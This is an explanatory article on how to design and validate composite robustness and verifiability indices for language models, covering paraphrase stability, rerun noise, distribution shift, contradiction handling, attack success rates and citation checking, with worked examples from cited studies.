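# Composite robustness and verifiability indices for language models: how to build them, test their components for overlap and check their validity

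## What a composite index measures and what it has to show

A composite index of a language model combines several separate measurements of the model into one score, using a stated formula. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers mostly compare them by accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't show whether the answers hold up when the questions or circumstances change, or whether a reader can check them. Composite indices of robustness and verifiability are meant to measure roughly these two properties.

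Suppose a buyer needs a model for mathematical problems and is choosing between two Qwen 3 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 1.7 billion. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested both on 152 problems sampled from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On the original wording, the larger model answered 81.1% correctly and the smaller one 80.7%. If accuracy were all that mattered, the buyer should choose the smaller model to save money.

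The researchers then had another model reword each problem, discarded rewordings that failed either of two automated checks for a change of meaning, and ran the test again without random sampling. The grader's labels conflicted across wordings on 9.1% of the problems for the larger model and 21.5% for the smaller one. Average accuracy across all wordings dropped to 73.5% for the smaller model and rose slightly to 82.3% for the larger one, so the models tied on only one phrasing of the test.

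Accuracy can stay the same even when rewording the questions changes a model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the same 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote across wordings, yet the majority label differed from the original one on 23.1% of the questions. Correct answers gained on some questions offset those lost on others, and some of the changes may have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which does not affect accuracy. Answers also change in other model families. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, averaged over models, 15–30% of questions drew at least two different answers across paraphrases. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides and detected no loss of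 accuracy under paraphrase, although 8–23% of the answers changed.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen-2 7B, the smallest model tested in *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), had low accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks but the highest consistency of any model on both when only the random seed varied (95.8% and 92.5%). A model that always picked option B would score 100% on consistency. *SCORE* still argues that when two models have similar accuracy, the one that keeps making the same mistakes is arguably preferable. The buyer therefore needs several measurements, even though they want a single number.

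### Five components and no agreed definitions

A composite index can include five kinds of component. Perturbation stability is how far a model's answers stay the same, or stay correct, when someone rewords or lightly corrupts the input without changing its meaning. Out-of-distribution stability is how far performance holds on data that differ in kind from what the model was trained or first tested on. Contradiction handling covers whether a model detects conflicts in its input and avoids contradicting itself. Adversarial resilience is how far a model's behaviour stays correct or permitted when an attacker chooses inputs to make it fail. Verifiability is how far a reader can check the model's claims, for instance because it cites real sources that support them.

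Researchers do not agree on how to measure robustness or what it includes. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, write that the field lacks standard definitions and that evaluation is fragmented, with no unified metrics. They divide robustness into seven dimensions, including fairness under stress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, divide much the same literature into adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness and evaluation. They place hallucination, the confident production of false statements, under out-of-distribution robustness, while Kumar and Mishra place it under consistency of outputs.

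Neither survey lists verifiability as a dimension, and it is no easier to define. One designer might count how many cited sources exist, while another might count how many support the sentence that cites them. A model that cites real but irrelevant papers would score very high on the first measure and very low on the second.

Indices with similar names can measure different things. The Composite Reliability Score in *Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2025) averages calibration (whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, and uncertainty (whether the model is less sure when it is wrong). The overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is for AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, and averages consistency across repeated runs, predictability and robustness. Predictability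 here covers both calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures, so calibration and uncertainty make up two thirds of Salla and colleagues' score but only one third of Rabanser and colleagues'. Salla and colleagues' robustness tests also include adversarial word substitutions, while Rabanser and colleagues exclude all attacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists six dimensions of reliability, adding recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

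Probably neither score would have helped the buyer. Both robustness components compare accuracy before and after a change to the input. On TruthfulQA, the small Qwen model's accuracy was 16.9% with the original wording and averaged 18.3% across wordings. Rabanser and colleagues' ratio would therefore exceed one, and since they cap it at one, the model would get a perfect mark for robustness to rewording. Yet 39.2% of its question sets in the same test had conflicting labels. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency component would not detect these conflicts either, because it repeats a task under identical conditions.

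### Models in rows, components in columns

Tests of an index start from a table with one row for each model and one column for each component. Salla and colleagues print theirs in full:

| Model | Calibration | Robustness | Uncertainty | Printed index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
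| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The component columns matter more than the index in the last column, because readers can't check the index without them. The formula is a plain average, and the printed index matches it for the first seven models but not for the last three. Falcon-7B's components, for example, average 0.31, but its printed index is 0.52.

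A row can also stand for a model on one dataset. Faghih and colleagues ran 13 models on four benchmarks, which would give 52 rows. These would be less informative than rows from 52 different models, because each model's four rows reflect the same tendencies.

Analysis of such a table relies mainly on two statistics. The first, variance, measures how spread out a column is. It is the average squared distance of the models' scores from the column's average (though statisticians usually divide the sum of squares by one less than the number of models). The ten models in the table differ much more in calibration, which has a variance of 0.098, than in robustness, where the variance is 0.0077, about a thirteenth as much.

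Correlation describes whether two columns rise and fall together. For columns x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the usual coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A model raises the numerator if it is above average on both components or below average on both, and lowers it if it is above average on one and below on the other. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means no straight-line relation. In the table, robustness and uncertainty have a correlation of r = 0.90. This falls to 0.49 without the bottom two models, LLaMA-3-7B and Falcon-7B, which are far below average on both. With ten rows, a coefficient can depend heavily on which models the table includes.

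### Repeatable scores and meaningful scores

In psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological traits, a score is reliable if a second measurement would give the same result, and valid if it measures the property it is named after. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review attempts to apply both concepts to language models. Salla and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues, however, use "reliability" for a property of the model rather than of the score. An index of reliability in their sense can therefore still give different scores when the measurement is repeated.

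Salla and colleagues offer some evidence that their index is repeatable. They recalculated it on 100 random resamples of the data, report a variance below 0.02 for the high-ranked models, and conclude that a gap such as 0.75 versus 0.76 is meaningless. They probably mean the standard deviation, because a variance below 0.02 would allow a standard deviation of up to about 0.14, which is the whole gap between first and seventh place. In either case, the result is not evidence that the index is valid. The three smallest models in the table rank last, and a score that only tracked model size could be just as steady under resampling.

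Evidence of validity has to come from comparing the score with other measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics tests as an example. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should tend to be above average on the other. This agreement is called convergent validity. But if the mathematics scores correlated just as strongly with a geography quiz, there would be no grounds for attributing them to mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Discriminant validity is evidence that the score differs from measures of other things. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, combines the two in its recommendation that results should correlate "with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena".

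For an index of stability under rewording, convergent evidence might be agreement with a different team's paraphrase test, built from different questions. Discriminant evidence would be a clearly weaker correlation with accuracy on trivia questions. An index that agrees with the other paraphrase test but correlates about as strongly with trivia accuracy may still be useful for ranking models, but a trivia test could give the same ranking.

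### Symptoms or ingredients

Whether an index's components should correlate with one another depends on what the designer takes them to be. In a reflective index, the components are symptoms of one underlying property. Intelligence tests are the classic case. A person's intelligence is supposed to affect the score on every subtest, so the scores should rise and fall together. In a formative index, the components jointly make up the property. Bollen and Bauldry, in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, give the example of exposure to stressful life events, with items such as changing jobs, divorcing and moving home. These events add to a person's stress whether or not they tend to occur together. Bollen and Bauldry trace the distinction to the sociologist H. M. Blalock in the 1960s and say that awareness of it spread quickly after a 1991 article by Bollen and Lennox.

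*The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) suggests a thought test for telling reflective and formative indices apart, which is to ask whether all the item scores would change if the property changed. For example, an index might average a model's stability under synonym swaps, back-translation (into another language and back) and changes of tone. If the model became less sensitive to wording, all three should improve, so this index is reflective. Another index might average stability under rewording, resistance to prompts meant to unlock forbidden behaviour, and the share of cited sources that exist. Connecting the model to a search engine may well raise the share of real sources without changing the other two scores, so this index is formative.

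Most broad indices of robustness look formative on this test. Kumar and Mishra note that some dimensions of robustness reinforce each other while others may conflict. For instance, training a model to be fairer may reduce its performance on unfamiliar data. When improving one component can lower another, it is hard to interpret them as symptoms of a single property.

The designer has to choose between a reflective and a formative index before looking at the correlations, because the same correlation can support one and count against the other. Low correlation between components is evidence against a reflective index, since it suggests that the components do not share a cause. It is no objection to a formative index, so internal-consistency statistics such as Cronbach's alpha, which rise with the average correlation, are not a fair test of one. High correlation can even be a problem for a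 formative index because it suggests that some components are redundant, as Muñoz (2025) points out in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*. In Salla and colleagues' table, calibration and robustness correlate at 0.97. This would be reassuring for a reflective index, but Salla and colleagues define reliability as the integration of their three components, which sounds formative, so the index may not need both calibration and robustness.

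Choosing afterwards can also lead to "construct drift". Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, uses this term for cases where researchers start from a broad concept, delete the indicators that correlate weakly with the rest, and report what remains under the original name. A designer who dropped verifiability because it did not correlate with the other components would have a more coherent index, but it would no longer measure verifiability. Kruasom adds that statistical fit cannot justify the choice, because models that make different causal claims can fit the same data equally well.

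Calling an index formative does not remove the need to justify it. Some methodologists doubt that formative models measure anything, because they think these models confuse a property with its causes. Bollen and Bauldry distinguish the causes of a property from the ingredients of a weighted sum, which need not have anything in common. An average of three columns is a weighted sum of this kind. Its designer still has to argue that the components cover what the name promises, that each adds something the others lack, and that the total relates sensibly to outside measures.

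The designer also has to justify averaging. Rabanser and colleagues measure safety, meaning how often and how badly an agent breaks its constraints, but they leave it out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well on average.

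## Measuring the components

Each component reduces a model's results on a set of test inputs to one number. The designer has to decide how to alter the inputs, what counts as a failure and which denominator to use, and even small differences in these choices matter. *perturber* (2026) presents a software tool with 68 standardised ways of rewording or corrupting text, because researchers have been writing their own versions of the same alterations and their results can't be compared directly.

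### Perturbation stability

To measure perturbation stability, a tester needs questions with known answers and at least one altered version of each question that keeps its meaning. The simplest score is accuracy retained:

accuracy retained = accuracy on altered questions / accuracy on original questions

A score of 1 means no net loss, but losses and gains can cancel, as they did for the small Qwen model on TruthfulQA. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in the original wording and 80 correctly after rewording, but not the same 80:

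| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong on the original | 10 | 10 |

The accuracy drop is 0 and accuracy retained is 100%, but 20 questions changed between right and wrong, so the correctness flip rate is 20%. The answer flip rate, which also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, could be as high as 30%, because the model may have given two different wrong answers to the ten questions in the bottom right cell. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a flip only when a right answer becomes wrong, which would give 10 flips here. Readers of a published index therefore have to check which changes its "flip rate" counts.

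Models with the same flip rate can also lose different amounts of accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under one type of alteration. Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 percentage points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8, because more of GPT-4.1-Nano's changes were from right to wrong.

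An older alternative to accuracy retained is the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the same ratio, usually calculated for each question and then averaged. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in it. First, it weights gains and losses unequally, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. Second, it is undefined when the original answer was wrong and an altered version was right, because the formula divides by zero, so testers leave those questions out. In the example above, this would remove all ten gains, and the other 90 questions would show an average drop of 11%, although accuracy did not change.

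Ackerman and colleagues proposed Cohen's h instead, a standard statistic for comparing two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √(score after) − 2 arcsin √(score before)

Cohen's h runs from −π to π, and the researchers divide it by π to get a scale from −1 to 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 then scores −0.5, and the opposite rise scores +0.5. They tested seven models on three datasets, using typos, changes of capitalisation, paraphrases and, on one dataset, added irrelevant passages. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 70B averaged −0.04 when gains and losses could cancel. The average of the absolute values, which shows how much the answers changed in either direction, was 0.15.

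With one rewording per question and right-or-wrong marking, h divided by π can only be −1, 0 or 1, so its average absolute value is the correctness flip rate. It adds information beyond the flip rate only when each question has several variants. It also favours weak models. Flan-T5-XXL answered 13% of the PopQA questions correctly and had one of the two lowest absolute scores (0.06), probably because a model that is nearly always wrong has few right answers that a rewording could turn wrong.

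With several versions of each question, a tester can compare every answer with every other one. Nalbandyan and colleagues do this in their SCORE protocol, which covers two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU-Pro and AGIEval) and the MATH competition problems. They put each question into ten differently worded prompts. On the multiple-choice sets they also reorder the options so that the correct one appears in each position. Finally, they run one fixed prompt with five random seeds. For each question with k answers, the consistency rate is

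consistency = number of matching pairs of answers / [k(k − 1)/2]

averaged over all questions. (The printed formula counts every pair twice on top and once below, so perfect consistency would come out at 200%, but the reported results are clearly on the ordinary scale.) If a model answers A under eight prompts and B under two, 29 of the 45 pairs match, which gives 64%. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses the share of answers that agree with the most common one, which would be 80% for the same ten answers.

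SCORE reports mean accuracy, the range from lowest to highest accuracy, and consistency. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 70B across the prompts but slightly less consistent (70.8% against 72%). Reordering the answer options widened the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and 70B from 1 point (70.5% and 69.5%) to 12 points (75% and 63%). An index's scores also depend on which prompts it includes. One of the ten prompts, an instruction to reply with only a single letter, lowered accuracy so much that Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their further analysis.

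Consistency also depends on how many answers are possible. A model that guesses evenly at random matches itself on 10% of pairs when there are ten options and 50% when there are two. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). At these chance rates, 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.69 with ten options and 0.44 with two.

### Subtracting rerun noise

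The table of 70, 10, 10 and 10 could arise even if rewording had no effect. Suppose a model always solves 60 of the 100 questions and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 40. It gets about 80 right on the first run. On a second run with the same wording, about ten of the 20 lucky successes fail and about ten of the 20 earlier failures succeed, so it again gets about 80 right. Rerun noise alone has produced a flip rate of about 20%.

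The problem is worse if the tester scores only the questions that the model got right at first. Accuracy on all 100 questions stays at 80%, but accuracy on the 80 initially correct ones falls from 100% to 87.5% (70 out of 80). This selection includes questions the model got right by chance but excludes those it got wrong by chance, so noise can only lower the score. On a test containing only questions that the model solves half the time, it would appear to lose half of its correct answers even if the rewording had no effect.

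The amount of noise depends on the model and the task. In SCORE's seed test, which kept the prompt the same, no model's answers matched on more than 74.6% of pairs on MATH. Across seeds, 85% of predictions were identical for the easiest problems and 29.6% for the hardest. SCORE's overall consistency rate averages this test with the other two, so it includes rerun noise. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of the same queries and found that 5.37% of results changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, so subtracting the same noise figure from every model would be unfair.

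Testers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero, but this doesn't always remove all the noise. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times at temperature zero on 150 tasks that involve calling software tools. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed result at least once. They then tried four wordings. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, but the reported spreads imply that its results differed on about 3–4% of calls between two wordings, compared with roughly 1% between two runs of the same wording.

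Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, build the correction into their score. They studied 25 judges, meaning models that grade other models' output, on 880 items. Their score is

corrected score = agreement across two wordings − agreement across two runs of the same wording

A negative result means that rewording costs more agreement than repetition does. These are three of the judges on one task, rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5:

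| Judge | Agreement when reworded | Agreement when repeated | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the lowest raw agreement and the smallest corrected loss. It agrees with itself so rarely on repeated prompts that rewording can't lower agreement much further, so the small loss doesn't show that it is the most robust of the three. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any result where repeat agreement is below 0.90. They chose this threshold after a pilot in which a misconfigured setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. The threshold itself affects the measured loss, because it selects on repeat agreement, one of the two numbers in the subtraction. Without it, the average loss on the coherence task falls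 from 0.181 to 0.158.

The subtraction can miss an effect of rewording. Let p be the chance that a model gets a question right in the original wording and q the chance after rewording. Two runs of the original wording get the same mark with probability p² + (1 − p)², and one run of each wording with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If p is 0.5, both expressions equal 0.5 whatever q is, so the corrected score is zero even if rewording lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.

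Running both wordings more than once solves this. If the runs are independent, the average of the two repeat agreements minus the agreement between wordings is exactly (p − q)², which is 0.25 in the coin-toss case. Squaring makes small effects hard to see, though, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 becomes only 0.01. If the budget allows many runs per question, estimating p and q directly and reporting the difference is clearer.

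Another option is to require more than one failure. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) restarts a model eight times after altering its reasoning, and applies three alternative criteria for counting it as robust on a problem: success in at least one run, in a majority of runs, or in every run. On a question where the model has a 50% chance of success in each run, it would pass 99.6% of the time under the loosest criterion, 36% under the majority rule and 0.4% under the strictest. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) compares models with a random baseline that has the same probability of success, and finds the models far more stable, so chance alone doesn't explain their stability. The comparison doesn't measure rerun noise, though, because a real model's failures are concentrated in the questions that are hard for it.

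Open-ended answers need a different measure of agreement. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) uses Jaccard similarity to compare the sets of products that a model recommends. Jaccard similarity is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. To get a rerun baseline, the paper repeats 50 prompts 30 times in each of four model settings.

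If a component is meant to measure sensitivity to a specific change, such as an uncertain tone, the effect of ordinary paraphrasing has to be subtracted as well as rerun noise. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested such changes on medical cases. Of 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise, 12 were no larger than the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. The models were sensitive to wording in general, and the test detected little additional effect from the particular tone.

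### When a stable score is misleading

A model can be stable because it ignores its input. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed a judge's grading criterion but left the graded answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped, but it stayed the same in 83.2% of cases for answers from one model and 67.8% for answers from another. This judge might well score high on a paraphrase test. Adding edits that change the correct answer would expose the problem, and the index could then report how often the model changes its answer when it should.

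Formatting errors can also be mistaken for fragility. In Chen and colleagues' tests, output that the grading software couldn't parse made up 30% of the failures of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 7% for a 70-billion-parameter one and under 1% for Gemini. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found that, for one answer template, the apparent performance loss from compressing a model was roughly twice as large under strict marking as when only the content was marked. It recommends comparing fragility only within one answer format, after correcting for chance, and reporting template failures separately from wrong answers.

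The choice of questions can bias a stability score against a particular model. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 31,600 multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings, and kept the roughly one-third that the model answered reliably correctly under some wordings but not all. Choi's score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings, so a higher score means more stable accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B came last of ten models, with 2.186 on general knowledge (an average standard deviation of about 0.22). Mistral 7B was less accurate but scored 2.663 (about 0.16). Llama may really be less stable, but this comparison can't establish that, because Choi selected the questions for Llama's instability.

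The strength of the alteration matters as well. Two models may lose the same small amount of accuracy with one typo per question but differ widely with five. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) therefore alters 100 school mathematics problems at several strengths. To get a single number for an index, its designer can average the results over a range of strengths, as long as they report the range. Better still, they can publish the raw results. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) releases data on whether each model answered each question correctly under each of 26 test configurations, so readers can calculate whichever stability measure they prefer.

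### Out-of-distribution stability

Out-of-distribution stability is calculated in the same way as accuracy retained, by dividing accuracy on unfamiliar data by accuracy on familiar data. The unfamiliar data usually consist of new questions rather than rewordings of the old ones, so there is no flip rate to calculate, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets affects the score.

The designer first has to specify what kind of shift the test represents. Kumar and Mishra distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept shift, where the relation between input and correct answer changes. A model that has mostly seen news articles faces a covariate shift when it has to summarise medical notes. A change in tax law causes a concept shift, because the same question now has a different correct answer. A model that keeps giving its old answer is then consistent but wrong,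 so the component has to score correctness rather than consistency.

Establishing that the data are unfamiliar is harder, because developers of most commercial models don't disclose what they trained on. Partly to avoid this problem, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) wrote new questions about life cycle assessment, the accounting of a product's environmental impacts, for *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*. They still warn that nobody can guarantee that future benchmarks won't overlap with training data while those data remain secret.

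Contamination, meaning test questions that leaked into the training data, can push the score in either direction. For example, three models that would each solve 70% of new problems can get different scores. The first has memorised part of the familiar benchmark, scores 90% on it and 70% on the unfamiliar one, and so retains 78% of its accuracy. The second has seen neither benchmark and retains 100%. The third has memorised parts of both, scores 90% on each, and also retains 100%, so it scores higher on this component than the first model despite having memorised more.

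One possible direct measure of familiarity is the probability that a model assigns to a question's text. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tested whether this measure predicts robust answers. More familiar questions had less robust answers on one set of problems (0.358, where 0.5 means no relation) and more robust answers on another (0.683). Harder problems were also more familiar to every model, so a designer who sorted questions by probability could easily end up sorting them by difficulty.

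GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test of this kind, shows why the comparison needs careful statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school mathematics problems from a public benchmark and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, which the researchers attributed to limits in the models' logical reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, and found a statistically significant change for only eight.

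Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. They gave each question a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem with the numbers 5 and 12 has a load of about 1.8, and the same problem with 48 and 125 has a load of about 3.8. Controlling for this load removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases. So a change that seems superficial can make the arithmetic harder. Before interpreting a drop as a failure to generalise, a designer should check that the new data aren't more difficult, for instance by matching the two sets on number size, length and steps required.

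### Contradiction handling

Contradiction handling includes detecting conflicts and avoiding self-contradiction, and can also include keeping a correct answer when a user disputes it. These three behaviours need different tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

To test detection, the tester plants a conflict in some documents, such as two different dates for the same operation, and asks the model whether the document is consistent. The obvious score is the share of planted conflicts that the model reports. But a model that reports a conflict in every document would get 100%, so the test also needs clean documents. A simple score that uses both is

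detection score = share of conflicts reported − share of clean documents wrongly flagged

Suppose one model flags 90 of 100 documents with conflicts and 80 of 100 clean ones, while another flags 60 with conflicts and 5 clean ones. The score is the share of conflicting documents flagged minus the share of clean ones flagged. The first model finds more conflicts but scores 0.10, against 0.55 for the second. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) also separates bias (how readily a model reports an error) from discrimination (whether it can tell faulty text from sound text). It runs each model with a neutral prompt and again with an instruction to prefer "no error" in ambiguous cases, to test whether added caution changes bias without improving discrimination. An index that uses only one prompt can't separate a model's caution from its ability to detect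 errors.

Kumar and Mishra list self-contradiction, within one response or across related prompts, as a failure of consistency. The usual way to automate the check is an entailment classifier, a model that reads two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The tester splits the response, or several turns of a conversation, into separate statements, runs the classifier on every pair and calculates

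self-consistency = 1 − number of contradictory pairs / number of pairs

When the model solves a problem in steps, the statements can be its intermediate conclusions. Contradictions between these are much harder for the classifier to detect than a direct negation. For example, it has to recognise that "the tank holds 40 litres" conflicts with a later line that divides 60 litres by two.

Very short answers do well on such tests. An answer with two statements has one pair to check, and an answer with ten has 45. If each pair has a 1% chance of being flagged, the short answer has a 1% chance of at least one flag and the long one has a 36% chance, assuming the pairs are independent. Dividing by the number of pairs, as the formula does, corrects for this difference but not for answers that say little. "It depends on several factors", for example, contradicts almost nothing. A one-word answer has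 no pairs, so the tester has to decide whether to leave it out or score it as perfect. Requiring every model to cover the same list of facts would make the comparison fairer.

The classifier also makes mistakes. Kumar and Mishra describe how models trained on entailment data learn shortcuts, such as treating "no" or "never" as signs of contradiction or relying on how many words two sentences share. A classifier that learned the first shortcut would penalise a model that writes "never exceed this dose" more than one that writes "stay below this dose". Someone has to check a sample of the classifier's labels by hand before using its output as a component.

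To measure yielding under challenge, the tester asks a question, then objects to the answer without offering new evidence. The score is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons, so a model that abandons 16 of 80 correct answers has a yielding rate of 20%. Some of those 16 answers might have changed without the objection, a problem shared by all scores that start from initially correct answers. To correct for this, the tester subtracts the rate at which the model abandons correct answers after a neutral follow-up, such as a request to answer once more.

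A model that never changes its answer has a yielding rate of zero, but most users don't want such a model. The test therefore needs a second half in which the model's first answer is wrong and the objection gives a good reason. A useful component rewards models that keep right answers and correct wrong ones. The index can also count the same failure twice, because a model that yields to every objection contradicts its own earlier turn each time and would lose points for both yielding and contradicting itself.

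### Adversarial resilience

A test of adversarial resilience applies a set of attacks to a set of tasks, such as questions that the model normally answers correctly or requests that it should refuse. The basic score is

attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

and resilience is 1 minus this rate. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines empirical robustness this way and ties it to a fixed family of attacks. A model with 95% resilience against one family may have much less against another, so an index has to name the attacks it used. As new ones appear, old scores also become out of date in a way that paraphrase scores don't.

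The success rate is an average, but an attacker may need only one success. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) defines both worst-case and average-case robustness for models that sort inputs into categories. A model is robust in the worst case at a given input only if every sufficiently similar input gets the same label. Its average-case robustness is the probability that a randomly chosen similar input gets the same label. If one of 1,000 similar inputs changes the label, average-case robustness is 99.9% and the model fails the worst-case test.

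Proving worst-case robustness is infeasible for large models because the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. Levy and colleagues instead estimate average-case robustness by replacing words with similar ones, testing up to 1,000 versions of each sentence. On networks small enough for an exact count, their estimates were off by at most 1%. But the method doesn't search for harmful versions, as an attacker would, so a score from random word swaps measures perturbation stability. An index that has both a paraphrase column and an "adversarial" column made of random swaps may therefore measure the same thing twice.

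Most published tests fall between the two definitions because they involve a limited search for failures. The result depends on the attacker's budget, meaning the number of attempts, computing power and access to the model's internals. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. If s is 2%, this chance is 2% after one attempt, 18% after ten and 87% after 100. The same model could therefore have a resilience of 98% in an index that allows one attempt and 13% in an index that allows 100.

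Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests may fail however often the attacker tries and others may succeed early, so the true curve usually flattens sooner than the formula predicts. This is a good reason to measure the curve at several attempt budgets instead of extrapolating from one attempt. The ranking of two models can also change with the budget, if one resists casual attempts better and the other resists persistent ones.

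A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on tests with forbidden requests, so the tester should also include harmless requests that look similar and report how many the model answers. When a judge model decides whether an attack succeeded, the judge's sensitivity to wording affects the resilience score. Bellibatlu and colleagues' repeat-and-reword test can measure the size of this effect.

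### Verifiability

Verifiability needs a set of answers that contain factual claims, along with any sources they cite. There are three things to count:

- existence = citations that refer to a real source / all citations
- support = citations whose source backs the claim / all citations
- coverage = claims with a citation / all claims

An index that reports "citation accuracy" without coverage rewards models for citing less. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and gives one citation for each of ten of them. Nine of the ten sources exist, and six support the claim. Existence is 90%, support 60% and coverage 50%, but a reader could confirm only 6 of the 20 claims (30%) by following a citation. A model that cited a safe source for just one of the 20 claims would get 100% on existence and support, with a coverage of 5%.

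Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, tested whether references generated by language models exist. They asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science, and varied whether the models could search online and reason step by step. They extracted 331,809 citations from the replies. Their software looked up each citation in bibliographic databases, then on the web, and counted it as valid if its title was at least 90% similar to the title of a source it found.

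This test classified 50.29% of the citations as invalid. DeepSeek's model had the lowest rate of invalid citations (14.23%) and Tencent's Hunyuan the highest (94.93%). Online search and step-by-step reasoning did not consistently change the rate. The researchers checked 400 citations of each kind by hand and confirmed the software's label for all of the valid ones and 98% of the invalid ones.

The rates leave out replies that the software couldn't parse. Each model should have produced 28,800 citations, but the number extracted ranged from 28,800 for Claude Sonnet 4 down to 11,090 for ByteDance's model. Kimi K2 had a lower invalid rate than Llama 4 Maverick (41.86% against 45.84%), but if missing citations count as failures, Llama ranks higher, with 52.5% of the requested citations valid against Kimi's 50.4%.

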